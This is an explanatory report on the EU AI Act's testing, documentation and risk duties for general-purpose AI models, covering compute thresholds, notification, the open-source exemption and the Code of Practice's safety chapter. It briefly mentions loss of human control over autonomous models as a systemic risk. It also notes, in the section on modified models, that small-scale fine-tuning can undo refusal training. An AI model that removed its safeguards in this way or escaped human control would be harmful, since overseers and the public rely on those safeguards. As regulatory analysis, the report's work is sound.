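# Testing and safety evaluation of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

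## The law, its timetable and who applies it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, as a regulation, binds companies directly in every member state. Most of its articles cover AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build such products. Every company that supplies such a model in the EU must document it. Suppliers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

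The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office, whose decisions legally count as the Commission's own under the Act. The AI Board, with one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and the national governments on applying the Act consistently. The Scientific Panel, a group of experts independent of every AI company, advises the AI Office and can alert it to models that may pose large-scale risks. National authorities supervise most other AI products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

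### Why models have their own rules

The Act's rules for AI systems depend on what a system is for. A program that scores the creditworthiness of bank customers is on the list of high-risk systems, so its maker must meet detailed requirements that don't apply to a program that drafts advertising copy. This method works badly for a model that can do both jobs, since its developer may not know what customers will build with it, and a weakness in the model can pass into all their products. The Commission explained in its *General FAQ* on Chapter V, from late 2024, that the system rules depend on the context of use, while the model rules apply to the model itself, however people use it.

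Suppose a software firm builds the credit-scoring program on a language model that it licenses from another company. The software firm is responsible for the program, while the other company is responsible for the model and must give the firm enough information to meet the firm's own obligations. A company that makes both the model and the product must comply with both sets of rules. In the same *General FAQ*, the Commission left it to the drafters of the later Code of Practice to decide which safeguards belong in the model and which in the product around it. This affects testing, because a model can behave quite differently with and without the filters that a product adds.

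### Definitions

The definitions are in Article 3, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces with the latest changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A general-purpose AI model is one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Developers usually train such models on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict parts of its own training data. The definition mentions this as typical but does not require it. The definition applies whether a company offers the model for download or only through an online interface.

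The provider is the company, person, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether it charges for the model or gives it away. A company based outside the EU, such as one in California, is also a provider if it supplies a model in the EU, but it must normally appoint a representative established in the EU first. A company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data), can become the provider of a new model. In 2024 the Commission took the view that such a company's documentation duties should then cover only the modification.

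Most of the duties depend on the model being placed on the market, which happens the first time anyone supplies it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. According to the *General FAQ*, which relies on one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and then supplies that system or puts it to use in the EU. An exception applies to models used only for internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it does not cover the most capable models. On this reading, a company that runs one of those models only for its own staff in the EU may owe the full set of duties before any customer has access.

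Systemic risk is the concept that separates those models from the rest. The definition has several parts:

- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
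- It must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies and products that depend on the model.

The Commission's examples of systemic risk include help with chemical or biological weapons, loss of human control over an autonomous model, offensive hacking, and large-scale manipulation. Ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer about train times, are not systemic risks, even when a very capable model makes them.

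The definition compares each model with the most advanced ones of its day, so the group of models it covers changes as the field advances. A model can be among the most capable at release and ordinary two years later. The Act presumes that a model meets the definition if its training used more than a set amount of computation, currently 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can also designate models itself. In this report, "systemic-risk model" means a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

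### Article 53 and Article 55

The Act has two layers of duties, and the first, in Article 53, applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the model's training content. Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers that training produces) and architecture public, unless it is a systemic-risk model.

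Article 53 requires providers to describe their testing process and evaluation results in the technical documentation. It does not require them to run any particular test, so a provider that has done little testing will not have much to document.

Article 55 adds further duties for providers of systemic-risk models only. Article 55(1)(a), the legal basis for nearly all the testing discussed below, requires them to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Model evaluation, in ordinary usage, is any method of finding out what a model can do or tends to do. Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, is testing in which evaluators try to make the model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards. Article 3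 does not define either term, or "state of the art", but the latter phrase clearly implies that a method that was good enough when the duty began may not be good enough once evaluators have found a better one.

The other points of Article 55(1) are as follows, in paraphrase:

- Under point (b), providers must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, whether they arise from developing the model, from placing it on the market or from its use.
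- Under point (c), they must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate.
- Under point (d), they must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure on which it runs.

Points (a) and (b) overlap, and the Commission has tended to treat the first as a means to the second. In the *General FAQ* it described providers as assessing and mitigating systemic risks "in particular by performing model evaluations". Its online overview, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, lists only notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity for systemic-risk models, and omits evaluation. If this reading is right, reporting benchmark scores is not enough to meet the duty, and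 the provider also has to explain what the scores imply about a risk and mitigate the risk if the scores are bad.

Because point (b) includes the word "development", it also applies before release, although the Act otherwise exempts research and testing at that stage. The Commission reached this conclusion in 2024 and said it expected discussions with providers to start early in development.

Point (c) of Article 55 places the duty to report serious incidents on providers of *models*, but Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It is debatable how far this definition fits an incident involving a model outside any finished product.

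### The Code of Practice, the guidelines and harmonised standards

Article 55 is too short for a company to design a testing programme from its wording alone. The main document that supplies the missing detail is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts in computer science, AI governance and law wrote the Code in a process organised by the AI Office. They chaired or vice-chaired four working groups and drew on submissions from about 1,000 participants. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53. Its chapter on safety and security, which is much more demanding, covers Article 55 and concerns only the few providers of systemic-risk models. The European Commission's official page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 organisations that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral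 AI and OpenAI.

Unlike the Act, the Code is voluntary. Providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which the Commission says reduces paperwork and gives more legal certainty. Those that don't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". All providers have the same underlying duties and face the same maximum fine for breaching them, whether or not they sign. The actual fine may differ, because according to the *General FAQ* the AI Office should take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when setting it.

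The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover who has to comply and when, for instance what counts as a general-purpose model and who counts as its provider, whereas the Code covers what to do. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company can dispute the Commission's reading, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the last word, but few providers are likely to plan on such a challenge. A further document, the template for the public summary of training content, is mandatory.

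A harmonised standard would carry more legal weight than the Code. It is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Authorities must start from the assumption that a provider complying with the standard meets the legal duties it covers, a "presumption of conformity" that the Code does not give. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code only until a harmonised standard appears. The Commission's overview of the obligations refers providers to the guidelines, the template and the Code, and lists no harmonised standard for models. Point (a) thus requires "standardised protocols" while providers still have to take most of their guidance from the voluntary Code.

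The Code's status changed in 2026. The original Act let the Commission give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding legal measure. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, removed that power on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. The Commission and the Board had already assessed the existing Code favourably.

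Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code of practice, although the amendment removed the approval procedure. A recital of the Omnibus clarifies that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The same recital cites Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, where it presumably means Article 55(2). These drafting problems are unlikely to cause signatories much trouble, though a recital only helps to interpret the law and cannot replace an article.

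### The timetable

The duties for models began a year before the Commission could enforce them, and older models have longer to comply.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the Code of Practice |
| 18 July 2025 | Publication of the Commission's guidelines |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
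| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over models begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but the experts finished it ten weeks late, little more than three weeks before providers' duties began. The guidelines came eight days after the Code.

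A provider's duties at a given time depend on when it first supplied the model in the EU. If the model reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, Article 111(3) gives the provider until 2 August 2027 to comply. For models supplied on or after 2 August 2025, the duties apply immediately, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines.

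The Digital Omnibus delays the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, not the whole Act. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes this delay as the Omnibus's most consequential change in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The delay is sixteen months for stand-alone high-risk systems. In the earlier example, the language model has been subject to the Act since August 2025, provided it came to market after that date, but most of the requirements for the credit-scoring program built on it do not apply until December 2027.

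For models the Omnibus changed very little. Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification and the duties, are as they were, and so is the 2027 deadline for older models. Apart from the approval of codes, the changes that touch model providers are at the edges:

- The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, including cases where the two providers are separate companies in the same group. National authorities keep some areas, such as critical infrastructure and regulated products.
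- Providers of models may, exceptionally and under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data such as health or ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This is a permission and creates no duty to test for bias.
- The Act now contains an explicit requirement to give the AI Office adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the EU's budget procedure. A recital specifies that this includes enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

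## Which models must be tested and which need only be documented

A provider must test its model for systemic risk only if the model falls into the class defined in Article 51. In practice, this usually depends on the amount of computation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not normally treat a model as general-purpose below 10^23. Providers of models between those two figures must document them but do not normally have to test them.

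### The two thresholds

The Act itself sets the upper threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, gives two routes into the class of models with systemic risk. Either the model has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, so a model trained with less computation could in theory qualify on its capabilities alone.

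That possibility has had little practical effect so far. Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, a binding measure that the law empowers it to adopt itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make clear that, without such an act, only compute figures trigger the duty to notify. The Commission then gave work on the criteria lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. A company that matched the best models using, for example, 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be subject to the Article 55 duties without having to notify anyone.

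The lower threshold appears only in the guidelines and is not binding. The European Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission started from a recital under which models with at least a billion parameters (essentially the model's weights), trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. It estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its earlier draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. The Commission raised it after excluding from the comparison models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research.

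The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

### Estimating training compute

Providers can estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one European Commission example, a language model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, each of which can do at most 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% of that speed, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

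For large language models of the usual kind there is a simpler approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The formula multiplies by six because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to run the model forward and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Outsiders can apply the formula to any model if its developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data.

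| Model | Parameters used in the formula | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Hypothetical model | 49 billion active | 34 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | On the line |

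Meta and DeepSeek have published the inputs for the three real models. The result for Llama 3.1 405B agrees with an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR, as reported in *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* by the German trade magazine Digital Magazin. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for most closed models because the developers do not disclose the inputs.

The table uses the active parameter count for DeepSeek-V3 because the model is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are used for a given token, so the active figure is clearly the better one for estimating how many operations the training took. The guidelines define the parameter figure in the formula as the total number, which would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above the threshold. But the Commission offers the formula only for some "dense"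 models, in which every parameter is used for every token.

The last row shows that such a model needs 34 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold. That is a large but realistic amount, since two of the small models in the Commission's examples were trained on 36 trillion each.

The formula omits the extra computation needed to relate tokens to one another in very long inputs, which is negligible for most large models. It counts only the tokens entered into it, so an estimate based on pre-training, the long initial run on general data, misses later fine-tuning. It also omits the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Counting fine-tuning and synthetic data generation could put a model over the threshold if its pre-training estimate is already close.

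The rule for the 10^25 threshold is broader than the formula. Under the guidelines, providers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities before deployment, including:

- every operation that directly updates the model's parameters, in pre-training or fine-tuning;
- the work of generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded data (if a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts all 100);
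- the training of any existing weights that the provider merges into the model or uses as a starting point.

Providers can leave the computation they spend on evaluations and red-teaming out of the total that counts toward the threshold, so more safety testing doesn't move a model closer to it. They can also leave out failed experiments, publicly accessible synthetic data, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during fine-tuning. The training of a larger "parent" model that the new model learns from is excluded too. This last exclusion is more questionable, as discussed below.

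It is less clear how to count reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the ones that succeed. The guidelines do not mention these attempts by name, but the attempts look much like private synthetic data, so a cautious provider would count the compute used to generate all of them, including the failures.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. A provider could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the actual figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table would stay below the threshold even if its estimate were raised by 30%.

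### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. Providers usually know before the model meets the threshold, because companies allocate chips to a large training run well in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep monitoring, even after release, because the Commission treats all later training by the same provider as part of the same model. A model that at first needs only documentation can therefore require testing after further training.

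The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it. Providers send the notification through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Companies that were already training such a model when the duties began on 2 August 2025 had two weeks from that date to notify.

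A provider can contest the classification under Article 52(2), but it must do so with the notification and bears the burden of proof. Its main argument is that the model won't match the most advanced ones. The Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results to support this, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will have access to. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP presumably has an easier case than one at 10^26.

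The Commission does not accept safeguards as evidence that a model poses no systemic risk. If a model could help someone with a cyberattack but its provider blocks such requests, the Commission still considers the model to pose a systemic risk and treats the blocking as mitigation under Article 55. This seems right, since testing has to establish, among other things, whether safeguards work.

Contesting the classification does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the Article 55 duties have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider receives the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. Because the most advanced models keep improving, an argument that fails now could succeed later for a similar model.

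### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model that its provider never notified, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. If the provider failed to report a model that crossed the threshold, the duties apply from the moment of crossing and the provider risks a fine. If the model is below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision.

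For models below the threshold, the Commission has to consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* reproduces. They include:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can access;
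- the model's reach in the EU, with a high impact presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The criteria on reach are hard to reconcile with the definition of systemic risk, which refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission could designate a very popular but technically mediocre model. An efficient model that matches the leading models with much less compute would be a more obvious candidate.

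The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since that decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission has had these powers since August 2025. Article 52 also requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

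### Companies that modify another company's model

Thousands of companies fine-tune models they did not train, and it would make little sense to treat each one as the provider of a new model. The European Commission treats a company as a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as the indicator, so a company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original training.

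For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the number of parameters stays the same, using that much compute would mean training on roughly a third as much data as the original, or 5.2 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on a company's own documents uses a tiny fraction of that, and the Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion for now.

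A company that modifies a model but does not know and cannot estimate the compute used to train the original uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. For very large models, the fixed threshold is stricter than the normal rule. Someone modifying a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would become a provider after using 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the modification, about a quarter of the threshold that applies when the original compute is known.

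If the original model was below the upper threshold, a company that modifies it only has to document the modification and the data used for it. A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and meet all the requirements of Article 55, including testing.

The guidelines don't explicitly cover an intermediate case. Suppose a company takes another company's model, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it further with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The further training uses more than a third as much compute as the original, so the company becomes a provider. The rule on existing weights requires it to count the original training as well, which gives a total of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. On this reading, the company has a systemic-risk model, although neither company crossed the threshold with its own training.

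A weakness of the rule is that dangerous modifications can take little compute. Someone with access to a model's weights can often undo much of its training to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples, which takes far less than a third of the original compute. The general test mentions systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat such a person as a provider. But the *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure almost as a fixed rule, stating that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed it. The Commission justifies the figure by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will affect the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards, and cover them in its own risk assessment.

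When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's online interface, it may be unclear who is modifying it. The guidelines treat control over the weights as an important factor. The AI Office's later questions and answers also include operational control over the resulting system as a factor, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

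### What a provider below the threshold must document

Llama 3.1 70B, trained with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is a general-purpose model but falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Only Article 53 will apply to it unless the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk. Because it was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

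Section 1 of Annex XI sets the minimum content of the technical documentation for the AI Office. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, as well as the design of the training process, the training compute and the energy consumption. The provider must also describe where the data for training, testing and validation came from and how the provider selected and cleaned it. "Testing" here refers to data held back for measuring performance. The item closest to a safety check covers methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data, and it is required only "where applicable".

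**Annex XII** covers the information for companies that build products on the model. Its content is similar but more practical, such as the software the model needs, the formats it accepts and the maximum input length. The *General FAQ* stresses that providers must offer this information proactively, whereas the AI Office has to request the documentation meant for it.

The Model Documentation Form belongs to the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice and combines the two annexes in one document. Each item is marked to show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The form is a convenience for signatories and does not oblige them to run any safety test.

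The provider must publish a summary of the model's training data, using the Commission's template. The summary describes the main sources, such as public datasets, licensed material, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and lists the most heavily scraped internet domains. It is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. Because the summary is public, the Commission can easily notice when one is missing.

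A provider could meet all four obligations in Article 53 without testing how its model responds to dangerous requests, because the article only requires a description of whatever testing took place.

Section 2 of Annex XI applies only to systemic-risk models. Their providers must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the criteria, metrics, results and method for identifying the model's limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their internal or external adversarial testing, the adaptations they made to the model, such as fine-tuning it to behave safely, and the architecture of the system around it. Section 2 requires documentation, while the requirement to test these models comes from Article 55. Signatories of the Code record much of this information in the Model Report they give to the AI Office.

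Providers of models below the threshold can test voluntarily and may sign up to the Code's safety commitments. A company that builds a high-risk product on the model, such as the credit-scoring program from the previous section, will have to test that product once the high-risk rules apply. Those tests cover accuracy and robustness in one use, and nobody in the supply chain has a legal duty to find out whether the underlying model can, for example, help someone make a weapon.

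### The open-source exemption

Providers of qualifying open-source models have even fewer duties. They are exempt from the duties under both annexes and don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. The legislators reasoned that a model anyone can download and inspect is already fairly transparent. But published weights reveal little about training data, so these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary.

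The European Commission interprets the conditions quite strictly. The licence must allow everyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and how to use it. A licence does not qualify if it is limited to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires separate permission above a certain number of users.

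The Llama 3.1 licence has such a clause, for companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users when Meta released the model. On the Commission's reading, Llama 3.1 70B does not qualify for the exemption, even though people commonly call Llama models open source. Licences can require attribution and can exclude uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, provided these limits are proportionate and non-discriminatory.

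The provider also must not make money from access to the model. The Commission says this rules out charging a price, requiring users to buy support, offering the model only on the provider's own platform with advertising, and making access conditional on personal data that is not strictly needed for security. The provider may still sell optional services, such as a premium version with extra tools, as long as the model itself remains freely available.

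The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The provider of an open model above 10^25 FLOP must meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55, unless the Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk. This is reasonable because a provider cannot recall weights that people have downloaded and has little control over what they do with them. Providers of open models below the threshold have the fewest duties, even though they have just as little control over their models.

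### Compute as a proxy for danger

Training compute measures a model's danger only indirectly. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and capabilities are only part of what makes a model dangerous. The practical question is how often the threshold misclassifies models.

Training compute is less closely related to capability than it was when legislators chose the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute used to train major models, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. GPT-5 was still the more capable model. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found it more productive to put extra effort into the later stages of training than into a larger pre-training run. Both models were probably above 10^25 FLOP, so the finding does not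 affect their classification under the Act, but a threshold between their compute levels would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5.

Distillation is a more direct problem. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the smaller model picks up some of the larger one's abilities. The developer does not count the compute used to train the larger model. It should count the compute used to generate the outputs, if they are not public, but this is comparatively small. If the larger model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, it needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so generating a trillion tokens would take around 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding this to the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training a 70-billion-parameter model gives 7.1 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.

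The threshold also excludes the compute a model uses to answer prompts. Many recent models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and they often do better on difficult tasks when they can take more steps. A model with 49 billion active parameters uses about 5 × 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens and about 10^16 for one of 100,000 tokens, 200 times as much. The model's weights, training compute and legal class are the same in both cases, even if only the longer answer contains a working cyberattack. The Commission could take this difference into account only through designation, where the criteria include evaluations and access to tools.

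More efficient training methods worsen the problems with the compute threshold over time. Digital Magazin argues that a model with an efficient architecture could develop more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient model just above the threshold, and calls this a structural weakness of the criterion. DeepSeek's models made the issue prominent in early 2025, and the law firm Pinsent Masons discussed how they affected the relevance of FLOP under the Act.

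The threshold still has advantages that are hard to replace. A provider knows its planned compute before training starts, but can measure the model's capabilities only once the model exists. The AI Office can therefore start discussing risks with the provider while changes are still easy to make. Compute is also a single figure that a company can calculate without hiring safety experts. If classification depended on the results of dangerous-capability tests, every provider would have to run demanding tests to find out whether it had a duty to run them, and a provider that ran poor tests could escape the duty. This is probably the best argument for keeping some compute threshold as a first filter, with contestation and designation to correct misclassifications.

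Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by delegated act, without reopening the whole law, and has said that it could adjust the value or introduce additional thresholds. The MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (July 2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision.

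Pressure to update the threshold has grown since then. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The official text still had the original figure after the July 2026 amendments, and the European Commission's overview of the obligations describes the threshold as "currently under review".

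Those who want a higher threshold are mainly worried about models that cross the current one but are far from the most advanced. Raising it would exclude those models, but it would also exclude more of the efficient and distilled ones, so it makes sense only if the Commission is also willing to designate models based on their capabilities. At 10^26 FLOP, for example, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk, and neither would a newer, far more capable model trained with the same compute.

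## How the Code of Practice turns Article 55 into steps

A provider with a systemic-risk model has to turn the four points of Article 55(1) into a working plan. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out such a plan in its Safety and Security chapter. The plan has ten commitments, each with one or more measures, and several carry deadlines.

The steps are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose Aldine, a fairly large invented company, has signed the chapter and is about to train its first systemic-risk model. On 4 January 2027, it estimates that training will take 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. It starts training on 1 February and wants to launch the model in the EU on 1 September.

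| Latest date | What Aldine must do | Commitment | Point of Article 55(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | Notify the Commission of the model | None (Article 52) | None |
| 15 February 2027 | Approve its Safety and Security Framework | 1, 8 | (b) |
| 22 February 2027 | Give the AI Office the Framework | 1 | (b) |
| During training | Run lighter tests and protect the model's weights | 1, 6 | (a), (b), (d) |
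| Before launch | Complete a full risk assessment and put mitigations in place | 2 to 6 | (a), (b), (d) |
| 1 September 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report | 7 | (a), (b) |
| From launch | Monitor the model and report serious incidents | 3, 9 | (b), (c) |
| 1 March 2028 | Give the AI Office an updated Model Report | 7 | (a), (b) |

The chapter cites Article 55(1) only as a whole, so the last column matches each step to a point by its content.

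### The Safety and Security Framework

The Framework sets out how a signatory will assess and manage systemic risk across all its models. It mainly serves point (b) but also covers the evaluations under point (a) and the security measures under point (d). Aldine must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. The first deadline falls on 15 February, two weeks into the training run. The second matters only if a company launches less than six weeks after notifying, for instance because further training has pushed a nearly finished model over the threshold. Aldine must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of approving it.

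The Framework has to describe, at a high level, the measures that the company has taken or plans to take. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, interprets this as a description of how the company will meet Commitments 2 to 6, from identifying risks to securing the model. The chapter also asks for some specific items:

- the points in a model's life at which the company will run extra tests;
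- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including risk tiers and the safeguards each tier calls for;
- forecasts of when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far, with the assumptions behind them;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for which part of the work;
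- how the company will update the Framework.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, gives companies wording they can copy, though METR warns that it may not fully satisfy the Code. In July 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories meet under the AI Office's chairmanship, discussed clauses that let a company advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office wants companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

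The eighth commitment covers the allocation of responsibility. Aldine could, for example, make its head of research responsible for managing the risks of the models that the research produces. A chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development, would support and monitor that work. A committee of the supervisory board would oversee both, and an internal audit team would check for the board whether the arrangement is adequate. Under the chapter, a company with roughly this structure is presumed to meet the measure, as long as the structure suits the risks. Aldine must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must not retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities on reasonable grounds.

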